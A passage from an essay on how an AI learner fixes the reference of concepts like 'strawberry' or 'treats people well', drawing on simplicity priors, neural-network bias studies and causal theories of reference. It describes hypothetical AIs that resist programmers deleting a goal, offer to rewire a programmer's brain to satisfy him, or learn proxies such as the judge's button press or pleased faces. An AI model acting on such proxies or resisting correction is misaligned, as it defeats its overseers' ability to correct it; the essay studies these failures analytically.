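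*How to get value learning and reference wrong* (Steiner, 2019) gives an example of the same thing in teaching. With some gestures and bad Latin, you can get an ancient Roman to sort horses from other things. The word "equus" carries only a dozen or so bits, although a program that recognised horses might be very large. Potassium-40 is physically much simpler, since it is an atom with 19 protons and 21 neutrons. But to teach it to the Roman, you would first have to explain a good deal of physics, and that explanation would be many times longer than the word "equus".

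The length that matters for teaching is the length of the description in the pupil's own code. The Roman's code has a short entry for horses because he has seen and used them as humans do. A learner whose basic terms came from nuclear physics might find potassium-40 easy and horses extremely hard. Steiner wants an AI with short codes for concepts obvious to humans and long codes for alien ones. That goal seems right, but it requires the designer to build in human concepts, which the simplicity prior was supposed to make unnecessary. Steiner also warns that even a good code fails if some unwanted rule fits the examples better than the intended one.

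Ebtekar and colleagues propose replacing simplicity with *accessibility*, which fits the Roman well. Something is more accessible the shorter the pointer needed to pick it out, given all the information the learner already has. One can point to *Hamlet* by reciting it, by supplying a compressed file, by giving a command that downloads it, or, to someone who knows where to find the play, with the words "Text of Hamlet". Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a rival method can out-predict a learner that prefers accessible hypotheses only to the extent that the rival's code already contains information about the data.

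This is a good reason for a learner to favour hypotheses that are simple given the information it has, but not a reason to expect the teacher and learner to have the same information. A language model trained on human text has much of our information, so "strawberry" is probably accessible to it in something like our sense. The argument is much less reassuring about a learner trained on sensor readings.

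### Does the world have a preferred vocabulary?

One reply is that the choice of language isn't arbitrary, because some languages suit the world better than others. Hutter asked in 2009 how to identify "natural" machines for measuring complexity. The problem is still open, although *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer: no family of machines that is good for induction can be broad enough to allow arbitrary weights on hypotheses. Sterkenburg suspects that any argument for one machine will turn out to be an argument for one set of assumptions about the data.

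David Lewis gave Putnam a bolder answer, that some groupings of things are more natural than others. On his view, which philosophers call *reference magnetism*, a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits how people use it. Green things resemble each other in a way that grue things do not, so "green" means green even if every use of the word so far fits "grue". Strawberries share an ancestry and a chemistry, so they form a more natural group than strawberries together with plastic copies, which share only an appearance. The view also deals with the shuffled language in which "London" referred to Everest, because the proxies of foggy things need not have anything in common except being proxies.

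Lewis's view needs some measure of naturalness, and the obvious one brings back the problem of length. On this measure, the properties in fundamental physics are perfectly natural, and other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in those terms. A definition of "strawberry" in terms of particles would be enormous. Williams objected in 2007 that naturalness can favour interpretations nobody intended. If a set of sentences is consistent and a program can list them, there is an interpretation on which they are all truths about whole numbers, with every predicate defined in arithmetic. If the arithmetical definitions were shorter than the physical ones, Lewis's view would favour this interpretation, even for sentences about strawberries.

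One reply is that a word for an observable thing must refer to something in the scene that causes people to use it, as Nimtz argued against the more far-fetched proxies. This causal requirement, rather than their lack of naturalness, rules out numbers. Another reply is to count species and chemical compounds as natural without defining them in terms of particles. This is a more plausible account of "strawberry", but it requires deciding which sciences count, and it is unclear whether any science has a category for rudeness.

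Reference magnets raise a more ordinary problem for value words. "Relieves pain" fits many uses of "treats people well", and may be a more natural property, since pain has a physiology. If naturalness counts for enough, the phrase refers to pain relief and most of us have been misusing it. Otherwise usage decides, and usage leaves rival interpretations open. Lewis's view requires weighing fit with usage against naturalness, and nobody has a principled way to set the weights.

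Even if Lewis was right about what the teacher's word refers to, the machine will act on its own way of sorting things. His natural properties help the designer only if they are also simple for the learner.

### What neural networks find simple

Researchers can measure which functions are simple for a neural network, at least for a small one. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis repeatedly set a small network's weights at random and recorded which function it computed each time. The functions that came up often were all simple.

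The best-known follow-up is *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025). The networks in this study took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave one yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers drew 100 million random settings of the weights for a ten-layer network. They measured each function's complexity by listing its 128 answers in a fixed order and compressing the list with Lempel–Ziv, a standard method that exploits repetition. The probability that a random setting produced a given function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the function's measured complexity, much as in the simplicity prior.

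They then tested whether this preference explains why networks learn. They weakened the preference, without removing it, by increasing the spread of the random starting weights. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the test half. When the target function was simple, the network with the strong preference did well and the one with the weaker preference did much worse. Both did badly on very complex targets.

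The weakened network still strongly favored simplicity, giving the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability. This was not enough to outweigh the number of complex functions, which grows as 2ᴷ with complexity K. A prior of 2⁻ᴷ exactly cancels that growth. If each function's weight fell only as 2⁻⁰·⁸ᴷ, functions of 100 bits would together receive about a million times as much weight as those near zero bits, and the network would usually end up with a complicated function.

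Mingard and colleagues, using a different measure of complexity, saw a similar pattern in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. They expect that much of the progress in large models comes from other preferences that training introduces, so the result is only a starting point for understanding current systems.

Their evidence shows that a network's preference for simplicity can be strong without settling the language in which simplicity is measured. In the main experiment, "simple" means that the answers are repetitive when listed in a certain order. Other measures gave similar results, but all of them measure simplicity in terms of the network's inputs, which are pixels if the network has a camera. Nothing here suggests that "fruit" has a short description in pixels, though a red, glossy, pitted surface might well have one. Sterkenburg similarly objects that, while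 it is interesting that networks behave as if they used a popular compression method, calling this an approximation of *the* universal simplicity prior adds nothing, since there are infinitely many such priors.

In the same experiment, the function that the strongly biased network found most often was typically simpler than the target. If the same holds outside this small setting, a learner shown examples of a complicated concept would tend to adopt a cruder one that fits them. For example, it might learn "leaves everyone in the room looking pleased" instead of "treats people well".

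More recent theory connects simplicity to weight decay, a standard training technique that pushes a network's weights towards zero. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) considers transformers, the kind of network behind language models, that apply the same layer in a loop and store each weight with limited precision. The smallest total weight such a network needs to compute a function grows in proportion to K / log₂K, where K is the length of the shortest program that computes the function, so keeping the weights small favours functions with short programs.

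The proof covers only the best possible network for each function, not the one that training finds. Musat also looked at networks with random weights, where the match with the universal prior seems to break down. The proof also shows only that the ratio of the two quantities approaches 1 in the limit. Adding 20 bits to a complexity of a million barely changes that ratio, so the theorem is true whichever language we use to define K. Yet the same 20 bits were enough to turn odds of 32,768 to 1 in favour of "strawberry" into 32 to 1 against.

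### A seed that grows in a shared world

People can teach each other concepts with very few examples, and an account of reference should explain how. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, imagines one person telling another, who has never seen an avocado, that avocados are edible. The listener doesn't need a list of all the avocados in the world, because a few examples or a short description are enough. Hu proposes that the speaker transmits a small *seed*, which grows into the full concept because both people live in the same world and have the same way of growing it. In another example, two agents watch a video of a cat. One marks the cat in the first frame, and the other follows it through the rest.

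Hu gives this a mathematical form. Take a record of experience, such as the video, and split it into two parts, the cat and everything else. The split must be reversible, meaning any two of the three (the video, the cat and the background) determine the third. A good split wastes few bits. Suppose the shortest description of the video is 1,000 bits long, and those of the cat and the background are 300 and 720. Describing the parts separately takes 1,020 bits, so this split wastes 20. Cutting the cat in half would probably waste far more, because the two halves share a lot of information.

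The learner grows a concept by assigning each disputed patch of the record to one of the two sides, in the simplest case the side that can describe it in fewer bits. Hu proves that the seeds must contain at least as many bits as the excess of the split they pick out. Knowing a seed can shorten a description by at most the seed's length, so with s bits of seed in total, describing the cat and the background separately still takes at least 1,020 − s bits. The learner could always put the whole video on one side, which would take at most 1,000 bits. It chooses the split with the shortest total description, so if it chose the cat, 1,020 − s is at most 1,000, and s is at least 20.

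This gives an attractive explanation of why some concepts are easy to teach. If a handful of examples is enough to convey a concept, the concept must divide experience without much waste. But the theorem does not guarantee the converse, that a small seed will grow into the concept the teacher had in mind, since several economical splits may fit the same seed. Hu shows that the number of splits within a given excess is finite, but his upper limit roughly doubles with each extra bit and exceeds a million at 20 bits.

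The account also requires the two agents to agree on a lot at the start. They must follow the same procedure with the same amount of computation, and they must measure length in the same language. In his practical methods for text, Hu measures length with a language model's probabilities and treats the model itself as part of the shared procedure. This is reasonable between two copies of one model, but between a person and a machine it assumes the common vocabulary that the seed was supposed to make unnecessary.

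The equations also hold only up to a margin that grows with the logarithm of the complexities involved. For a record of a billion bits, the logarithm is about 30, and the margin is an unspecified multiple of that. The 15-bit difference between "strawberry" and "thing with a strawberry's surface" would fall within that margin.

Short explanations also depend on a shared world. Hu grants that "horse" takes a long explanation for people who have never met one, because the speaker has to describe its anatomy and how it differs from other animals. The Roman has the same trouble with potassium-40. And a concept learned from a record can sort only what the record contains. If the record has no plastic avocados, "avocado" and "thing with an avocado's skin" apply to the same parts of it.

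A machine that had watched every hospital ward we have watched could generalize from the scene of the nurse explaining a procedure to either "treats people well" or "leaves everyone in the room looking pleased". If it describes the ward in terms of faces and voices, the second hypothesis will probably take fewer bits to state and so count as simpler.

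## Can causal contact with samples fix reference?

A machine that has learnt to describe treating people well as "leaving everyone in the room looking pleased" has a bad description. If the description determines the machine's goal, the machine has a different goal rather than a mistaken description of the right one. In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that descriptions usually don't determine what people's words refer to. Someone can describe a thing badly, or even falsely, and still refer to it, because a chain of causes runs from the thing to their use of the word. If something similar were true of machines, a bad description would be an error that the machine could later correct.

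### Ignorance and error

They attacked descriptivism. Raatikainen's *Theories of Reference* goes through the main counterexamples. Many people know only that Richard Feynman was a physicist, which is true of thousands of others, yet they can still ask a question about Feynman. A description can also fit the wrong person. Someone's only belief about Columbus might be that he was the first European in America. That description fits some unknown Viking, but when she says "Columbus was the first European in America", she says something false about Columbus, not something true about the Viking.

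In *Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference*, Soames describes a speaker who knows only that Cicero was the Roman orator who denounced Catiline, and that Catiline was the senator whom Cicero denounced. Each description would identify one man if something else had already identified the other. A learner that has only read text has an enormous number of descriptions like these.

In Kripke's alternative, parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it spreads to people who have never met the child and couldn't describe him. Kripke thought each new speaker must intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she doesn't meet this condition. Raatikainen stresses that she needs this intention only when she picks up the name, not every time she uses it. He is inclined to think that even this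 requirement is too strong, and that she only has to understand roughly how names work and not decide to use this one in a new way. A weaker requirement would be easier for a machine to meet.

### Samples with a hidden nature

Putnam applied the idea to words for kinds. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes is a substance he called XYZ instead of H₂O. XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, an English speaker on Earth and her double on Twin Earth would have described "water" identically. Putnam held that her word nevertheless applied only to H₂O, and her double's only to XYZ. If a traveller had brought her a flask of XYZ and she had called it water, she would have been wrong, even though nobody at the time could have detected the mistake.

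Soames explains how samples could fix reference. Speakers could introduce "water" as a word for whatever property explains why nearly all their samples are clear and drinkable, and boil and freeze at certain temperatures. They wouldn't need to know what the property is.

This is an attractive account of the strawberry task. If "strawberry" applies to whatever shares the hidden nature of nearly all the fruit on the pedestal, a plastic copy isn't a strawberry, however well it fools the person at the button. A few plastic copies among the samples would do no harm, because the account only requires nearly all of them to be real. More examples or a preference for short descriptions couldn't guarantee that plastic copies are excluded.

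Causal contact with samples can fix reference only if the samples have a hidden nature in common. Raatikainen describes a version of the causal theory, due to Stanford and Kitcher, in which speakers guess that one underlying property explains the features they have noticed. If the guess is wrong, the word may refer to nothing. Speakers also need some idea of what sort of kind they are naming, since a tiger is also a feline, a mammal and a predator (philosophers call this the qua problem).

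Raatikainen thinks the causal theory works best for proper names and for observable natural kinds, such as gold and tigers. Actions that people call "kind" may have no hidden nature in common. Philosophers have devised a moral version of Twin Earth to test whether value words refer the way "water" does. Soames's account of "green" may be a better model. He holds that "green" refers to whatever property of surfaces explains why green things look alike to people with normal colour vision. Perhaps "kind" refers to whatever property of certain actions explains why people respond to them as kind. In that case, a learner without those responses would have to study the people as well as the actions.

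### A goal the AI could be wrong about

When chemists found that water is H₂O, they learnt something about the stuff people already called "water". An AI that referred to kindness could begin with a crude idea of it and make similar discoveries. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) proposed a design with this aim, called *external reference semantics*. The AI treats its stated goals as hypotheses about something outside itself, which Yudkowsky calls "Friendliness", and what its programmers tell it as evidence.

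Suppose an AI has three goals, is certain that they are correct, and learns that its programmers want to delete the third. It predicts that it will achieve all three goals if it stops the programmers and only two if it doesn't, so it has a reason to stop them. An AI that regards the three goals as its best guess about Friendliness has no such reason, because it treats the deletion as evidence that the third goal was a mistake.

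Yudkowsky's AI treats its description of Friendliness as an approximation of something that neither it nor its programmers can change by editing the description. This avoids the faults of two similar-sounding designs. An AI that aims at "whatever is stored under my concept of Friendliness" can succeed by storing something easier there. An AI that aims at a fixed description can't do that, but it will resist improvements to the description.

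A worked example shows how the programmers' comments count as evidence. The AI thinks an action is 90% likely to be Friendly. Out of 100,000 possible cases, it expects the following.

| The action is | Programmers say "Friendly" | Programmers say "unFriendly" | Programmers say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

If the programmers say "Friendly", the probability rises to 72,000 out of 72,100, or 99.86%. If they say "unFriendly", it falls to 9 out of 9,009, or 0.1%. If they say nothing, it rises to about 95%, because programmers are more likely to comment on a bad action than a good one.

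The AI also has a reason to keep listening to its programmers. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the current description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, Yudkowsky puts the plan's chance of being Friendly at 81%. Cutting off the programmers would make it harder to improve the description, and so harder to achieve whatever it is missing.

This scheme is weak because nothing in the calculation identifies Friendliness. Friendliness is only whatever the programmers' comments are evidence about, and those comments are even better evidence about what the programmers approve of. Yudkowsky warned that unless someone defines such a system very carefully, its goals will probably become proxies for whatever signals can adjust them. In one of the book's imagined dialogues, a programmer objects that the AI has misunderstood its goal. The AI concludes that its real goal must be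 his satisfaction and offers to rewire his brain.

David Lewis thought that ordinary speakers rely on something like the AI's description of its target. For example, a speaker might associate a place name with "the place I have heard of under this name". Soames objects that this description picks out the right place only because something else has already connected the name to it. That is a good objection to a theory of how words first get their reference, but it is less of a problem for a learner that borrows a word from people who already use it successfully. An AI that aims at "whatever my programmers mean by 'Friendly'" has a definite target, provided they mean something definite.

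### Training as naming

Programmers may intend an AI's internal states to refer to something, but that doesn't settle whether they do. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss an imaginary neural network, SmartCredit, that gives a loan applicant a score of 550, which her bank reads as "high risk". Nothing in the network's weights looks like credit risk. Cappelen and Dever think the score's meaning depends on how the network is related to people and the world around it, and can no more be found in the weights than a banknote's value can be found in its threads.

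Cappelen and Dever also complain that philosophers have modelled their theories of reference too closely on human beings. SmartCredit has never named or pointed at anything, and it doesn't intend to use a term as its programmers do, so on a strict reading of Kripke its output would refer to nothing. They look for a more general pattern, of which human naming is one case, and propose that training can fix reference as naming does. On this view, SmartCredit's output means "high risk" because the programmers trained it on past borrowers they had labelled as high or low risk.

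Different versions of the causal account give different answers. Suppose a programmer, Pat, mistakenly labels three safe borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. The learner's output means "high risk, or one of A, B and C" if it means whatever the borrowers with that label have in common, but "high risk" if it means what Pat intended to mark. The second answer is more sensible here, but it depends on a human mind as well as on contact with samples. Pat might also make up some borrowers to get more data. There is no fact about whether an imaginary person is high risk, so those labels can only record what Pat thinks.

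Cappelen and Dever would choose between versions of the theory by asking which one gives the system's users the most knowledge. Suppose SmartCredit is bad at judging bitcoin speculators. One version of the theory implies that its output means "high risk", while another implies that it means "high risk, or a bitcoin speculator". Their test favours "high risk" if the bank refuses to lend to bitcoin speculators anyway, and the longer reading if the bank has no such policy.

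This is a reasonable way to interpret a credit program's output. But it means a new lending policy could change what the output refers to while every weight in the network stays the same. Someone who knew only what the output referred to, in this sense, could not safely predict the network's score for the next bitcoin speculator.

Self-correction is also harder to recognise than the example of water suggests. Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after training, until it disagrees with many of its original labels. It may have become better than its teachers at detecting cancer, found a different category that is more useful in medicine, or drifted to some pattern in blood chemistry that nobody cares about. They doubt that we can determine in which of these cases the output is still about cancer by simply applying Kripke's account. They find it plausible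 that many such questions have no answer until speakers decide on one.

Human words drift as well. "Madagascar" apparently once named part of the African mainland, and came to name the island because newcomers misunderstood the name. To allow for such changes, the philosopher Michael Devitt proposed that later uses of a word in the presence of a thing can also help tie the word to that thing. This is a sensible improvement to the theory, but it weakens the hope that the first samples will keep a machine's concept in place. If enough later training rewards the machine for pleased faces, its word for kindness might come to refer to pleasing people, and using the word that way would no longer be a mistake.

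### Do a language model's words refer?

A language model seems better placed than SmartCredit to satisfy Kripke's original account, because people have already used the words in its training text to refer to things. Sceptics reply that the model receives only strings of symbols, whose arrangement doesn't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, answer that the strings' history can fix their reference, even if the model has no access to that history.

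Mandelkern and Linzen compare two cases. In the first, Luke, who is taking a logic class, reads a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, and texts it to a friend. In the second, ants crawling through sand happen to trace the same sentence. Luke's message is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, but it is still about Peano, whereas the ants' pattern isn't about anyone. Luke knows nothing true about Peano that would explain the difference, so Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the explanation is the history of his word. A language model trained on the same sentence would have received the word with the same history.

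Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. The model would have to belong to our speech community in the right way, which may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. They leave open whether models can have such an intention, but warn against demanding more of models than of children, who refer to things without thinking about speech communities. They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and has learnt to write messages on a screen. Most people would agree that Izzy can refer to Peano. His case is a good reply to the view that reference requires sight or touch. But Izzy is a person and presumably has intentions, so his case can't show that a model has them.

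Ostertag's *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply to their argument in the same journal, *Computational Linguistics*, argues that a word's history isn't enough to give it a reference. History can explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, since there has never been any XYZ on Earth, but not why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, since everyone who has been near water has also been near oxygen.

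Ordinary speakers probably cannot restrict "water" to pure H₂O simply by deferring to chemists, because chemists use the word in other ways too. They ask for a glass of water, and in the laboratory they accept ordinary water for a warm bath but may need something more exact for an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to some of these uses and not others, which seems to require beliefs about how the uses differ.

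The same problem arises for "kind". The nurse who explained a procedure is part of the word's causal history, but so are the patient's relief and the approval of the person who described the scene.

Ostertag is right that history alone is not enough to fix reference. But the oxygen problem is about how a word first gets its reference, and Luke did not have to solve it to borrow the name "Peano". If something about human beings makes "water" refer to H₂O, a model might be able to borrow that reference in the same way, depending on what borrowing requires. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models have the right intentions, or if reference doesn't depend on deferring to other speakers, but he doubts that either condition holds.

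*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes a stricter view, citing Kripke for the claim that a speaker can borrow a reference only by intending to defer. Other philosophers try to explain reference without requiring that intention. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) compare simple text generators to copying machines. A photocopied page about Shakespeare is about Shakespeare because of its causal connection to the original, although the photocopier intends nothing. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, but argues that its designers' intentions can still give its output meaning.

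### The elm and the beech

The photocopier example suggests that it may be quite easy for a machine's words to refer, but that this may not matter much. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes a related complaint, that an appeal to history can make reference look like nothing more than a line from the output, through the training data, back to an object.

Putnam pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. When such a person says "elm", she still refers to elms, partly because she defers to experts who know the difference. Suppose a neighbour with one of each in his garden asks her to cut down the elm. She understands the words and can repeat the request accurately, but if she relies on her own idea of an elm, she may well cut down the beech.

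She could avoid this by admitting that she doesn't know which tree is which, and asking. Yudkowsky tried to design an AI that would do the same. The long history of the word "elm" makes it possible for her to be wrong about which trees are elms, but it doesn't ensure that she will ask.

Cappelen and Dever discuss a network that has learnt to recognise photographs of stop signs. A few bits of coloured tape on a sign can make such a network miss it, though a human driver would have little trouble recognising it. They infer that the network was tracking some complicated property of the images that happened to coincide with stop signs during training. If training works like naming, the network's output still means "stop sign", so missing the sign is a mistake, but a car that relied on the network would still drive through the junction.

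A language model's word "kind" might likewise refer to kindness because of centuries of human use, even while the model's actions are chosen by predicting who will look pleased. If the model outputs "The nurse was kind to lie about the diagnosis", that is a false statement about kindness, just as Luke's was a false statement about Peano, but the model may still recommend that the next nurse lie.

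## Does the AI learn the thing pointed at, or the pointing?

The strawberry on the pedestal is also a fruit, part of a plant and something red, and contact with it could tie a word to any of these. When light from the strawberry reaches the eye of the judge (the person at the button), she comes to believe that a strawberry is there and presses the button. The AI's word might therefore stand for her belief or the button press instead of the strawberry.

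Philosophers call the causal contact that first ties a word to its referent *grounding*. Any sample used to ground a word belongs to many kinds, and the *qua problem* ("qua" is Latin for "as") is the question of what makes the word refer to one of those kinds and not the others. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny's example is the echidna, a spiny, egg-laying mammal. Anyone who points at an echidna and names it is also pointing at a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate. Even if the name covers everything with the same underlying nature as the sample, that could mean only echidnas or every animal with a backbone.

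A teacher who points at an echidna can make her meaning less ambiguous by also pointing at a dog and saying no. A judge can't use a similar gesture to show that she means the strawberry rather than her belief about it, because every gesture she makes depends on what she believes.

### Adding a description

Devitt and Sterelny concluded that a speaker who grounds a word also needs a description in mind, such as "that animal species", a view called the *hybrid theory*. Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, sets out two conditions on the description: it must be true of the thing and informative enough to rule something out, which "that thing" is not. It needn't single out the species, because the speaker's contact with the animal settles which species is meant. Jutronić (2019) explains in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed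 Solutions* that people who merely borrow the word from other speakers don't need a true description. They could refer to whales while believing that whales were fish.

The hybrid theory's truth condition has an awkward consequence if the first speakers grounded "cat" with the description "that animal species". If cats turned out to be demons, the theory would imply that there are no cats, whereas Kripke thought we would conclude that cats are not animals.

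A description also needs terms that already refer to something. Reinikainen asks how "animal species" got its reference. If it required a broader description, that description required a broader one still, and the series has no obvious start. Children also learn "dog" before "animal", and find it more natural to classify a new object as a dog than as an animal. People seem able to ground some words without a description, perhaps because they are already inclined to sort things at the level of dogs and cats.

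An AI therefore can't use the hybrid answer if it lacks the concept used in the description. Telling it that "strawberry" names a kind of fruit helps if it already has the concept of fruit, as a language model probably does. A learner that models the world in pixels or particles would have to be taught "fruit" as well as "strawberry". The programmers do have the description, and if training works like naming, their intentions might settle what the AI's output means, but they wouldn't change how the AI sorts the next object. For "treats people well", the obvious description is "that moral quality", which may be harder to teach than the phrase itself.

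### Reinterpreting the description

Martin Kusch argued in 2006 that the added description reopens the sceptical problem Kripke raised with quus. Douglas (2018), in *The Qua-Problem and Meaning Scepticism*, illustrates the problem with the name "Kripke". Let Kripnam be Kripke before 2006 and Hilary Putnam afterwards. A sceptic suggests that "Kripke" has always referred to Kripnam. Replying that Putnam wasn't at the naming doesn't help, because Kripnam was there by definition, as Alexander Miller argues in *Kripke's Wittgenstein and Kripke's Causal-Historical Picture of Reference*.

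A hybrid theorist can say that the namer meant to name an individual, and Kripnam isn't one. The sceptic then suggests that by "individual" the namer meant "quindividual", which covers combinations like Kripnam. So the causal theory needs a description to solve the qua problem, but still can't answer the sceptic once it has one.

Douglas replies that other speakers would not accept "individual" as a word for Kripnam. He thinks the word's causal history determines which uses speakers accept, and that this limits what anyone can mean by it. *The qua-problem, meaning scepticism, and the life-world* (Jafarov, 2020) defends the hybrid theory with Edmund Husserl's notion of the life-world, roughly the everyday world that people share and take for granted.

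Jutronić objects that Douglas has explained how people pass a word on, but not how its first use got a reference. That seems right, and Douglas's answer raises a further difficulty for an AI. The AI can observe which uses of "strawberry" people accept, but people also accept the word for a convincing plastic one. If the AI makes acceptance its standard, it learns how people use the word rather than what the fruit is.

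Kusch's argument applies equally to every word, so it is not a special reason to reject descriptions. Nobody has ever meant "quindividual", and the worry makes no practical difference among people. It matters more in practice with an AI, because a programmer who supplies the label "fruit" to clarify "strawberry" can't assume that the AI attaches the label to a concept she would recognise.

### Letting causes choose

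Several philosophers have tried to do without the description. In 1984, Penelope Maddy looked for an answer in the brain. A lump of gold activates a certain structure of nerve cells in the person naming it. Gold bracelets activate it too, but yellow flowers and square pieces of cardboard don't, so Maddy infers that the person is responding to the metal and not to its colour or shape.

Maddy recognised that iron pyrites, or fool's gold, can also activate the structure, while a tiny piece of real gold may not. Something has to make these cases errors, and she argues that the world does so by determining what belongs to the same kind as the sample. Alexander Miller accepts that the world may determine this, but denies that this determines which of the sample's kinds the word names.

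Richard Miller proposed in 1992 that a speaker can use contact with a kangaroo to ground a word on kangaroos if the animal, as a kangaroo, causes her to acquire a reliable ability to recognise them. Jutronić objects that the animal also has the causal powers of a marsupial, and that the proposal doesn't settle whether the speaker will learn to recognise kangaroos or marsupials. Even if the proposal works, it has the unwelcome result that a network trained on strawberries could have its word grounded on red, pitted surfaces, if those are what it learns to detect reliably.

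Max Deutsch argued in 2021 that there was never a problem to solve. When hot acid breaks a glass beaker, the heat causes the break, not the acidity, and nobody finds this mysterious. Similarly, when Adam meets an unfamiliar animal and names it "elephant", he does so because it is an elephant, not because it is loud, and the word refers to the property that caused him to speak.

Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, replies that an effect usually has many relevant causes. On the test she uses, a property is relevant if the effect would not have happened without it. The thickness of the glass was therefore also relevant to the beaker's breaking. That is harmless because the break can have several causes, but a word needs a single referent. Adam would have said nothing if the elephant had been microscopic or on the other side of the world, or if he had not seen it, so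 its size, its location and his seeing it were all relevant too. And if he had already decided to call the next animal he met an "elephant", he would have given a mouse the same name.

Papic's argument seems to refute Deutsch's version. It also makes the strawberry task look worse, because by the same test the judge's belief is as relevant to the button press as the strawberry is.

Reinikainen proposes a more promising rule, that a word refers to whichever property explains the vast majority of the features the speaker perceived. A cat's genes and ancestry explain its whiskers, its hunting and arguably even its cuteness. Being a mammal explains fewer of its features, and having whiskers explains hardly any. Reinikainen calls a property that explains most of the others *super-explanatory*. To ground "animal" this way, the speaker would have to look at several species.

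This gives the right answer for strawberries, whose ancestry explains their taste and seeds as well as their colour, and it doesn't require the learner to have the concept of fruit. But Reinikainen admits that it doesn't explain why "cat" refers to cats and not to brief stages of them. He also can't say how much the samples must have in common. He argues that "witch" refers to nothing because nothing about the people accused of witchcraft made them a distinct kind. If acts of kindness are similarly mixed, the word "kind" has no referent under his rule either.

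The rule also assumes that the sample is the cat in front of the speaker, and Papic warns that this treats a large part of the qua problem as already solved. An AI that receives camera images and a record of button presses has to work out that the fruit is the sample, even though the judge's belief explains the presses better.

### The nearest cause

Roche and Sober ask in *Disjunction and Distality* what makes a perceptual belief about one thing and not another. Suppose that dogs and distant foxes both cause someone to form a certain belief. The *disjunction problem* is to explain why the belief is about dogs and not about dogs-or-distant-foxes. If it were about both, she could never mistake a distant fox for a dog. The *distality problem* is to explain why the belief is about dogs and not about the pattern on her retina, a nearer cause.

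They test theories on which only causes and probabilities settle what a belief is about. On one such theory, a signal is about whichever cause makes the signal most probable. To apply this to the button, suppose that the judge presses it 99% of the time when she believes there is a strawberry and 1% of the time when she doesn't. Suppose also that a real strawberry produces the belief 95% of the time. Then the probability of a press is

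- 0.99, given her belief
- 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.941, given a strawberry.

The strawberry affects the button only through her belief, so the probability of a press when there is a strawberry is a weighted average of 0.99, the probability when she believes there is one, and 0.01, the probability when she doesn't. It can reach 0.99 only if strawberries always convince her. On this theory, the press is therefore about her belief.

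Roche and Sober prove that theories based on correlation, one form of mutual information, or how much a cause raises the signal's probability also fail to pick out the more distant cause. A theory that selects the most probable cause given the signal can avoid this failure. But if real and plastic strawberries both sometimes lead to a press, it always selects "strawberry or plastic strawberry" over "strawberry", because the wider class is more probable.

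None of Roche and Sober's eight basic theories solves both problems, and neither does any of 240 combinations of them. An odd-looking theory that squares the probabilities solves both, though it fails a stricter version of the disjunction test. Roche and Sober regard the search as unfinished, and their proofs don't cover theories that use more than probabilities.

The philosopher Peter Schulte proposed one of these in 2018. On his account, a perception can be about a snake, rather than a snake-shaped image on the retina, only if a *constancy mechanism* produced it. One such mechanism lets us see a person walking away as staying the same size. One objection in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* is that a condition he adds to deal with a disjunction problem is ad hoc.

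A constancy mechanism might still be useful in the strawberry task. A strawberry stays the same from every angle while the pixels in its image change, so an AI with such a mechanism might represent the fruit rather than the image. That would guard against the AI holding a photograph up to the camera, but not against the judge's errors, because every label depends on what she believes, whatever the camera angle.

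### Predicting the judge's mistakes

A program that learns from labels searches for whatever predicts them best, which biases it towards causes close to the labels. Yudkowsky traces the labelling process from the strawberry farm to the strawberry, then to the person who puts it on the pedestal, the judge who sees and classifies it, and finally the button. The teacher wants to point at the strawberry, but she does so through the judge's mind and hand, which come later in the chain.

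A concept near the end of this chain already covers the strawberry, because strawberries cause presses, and it also covers whatever goes wrong along the way. Yudkowsky imagines that the judge slips on a banana peel and presses the button for a scarf. A concept that includes such accidents explains that label, while one about strawberries alone does not.

A simplicity prior favours "strawberry" at first, and it is possible to work out how long the advantage lasts. Suppose 1% of the labels are mistakes. A learner that uses "strawberry" has to treat the mistakes as random noise. It gives each expected label a probability of 0.99, which costs −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.0145 bits, and each mistake a probability of 0.01, which costs about 6.64 bits. The average cost per label is

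0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.081 bits.

The rival concept "whatever makes the button go down" predicts every mistake, so it needs no extra bits to encode noise, but it takes 200 more bits to describe than "strawberry". The two totals are equal after 200 / 0.081 labels, or about 2,500. If "strawberry" takes 40 bits to describe, as before, the totals are as follows.

| Labels | "Strawberry", including noise | "Whatever makes the button go down" |
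|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 bits | 240 bits |
| 1,000 | 121 bits | 240 bits |
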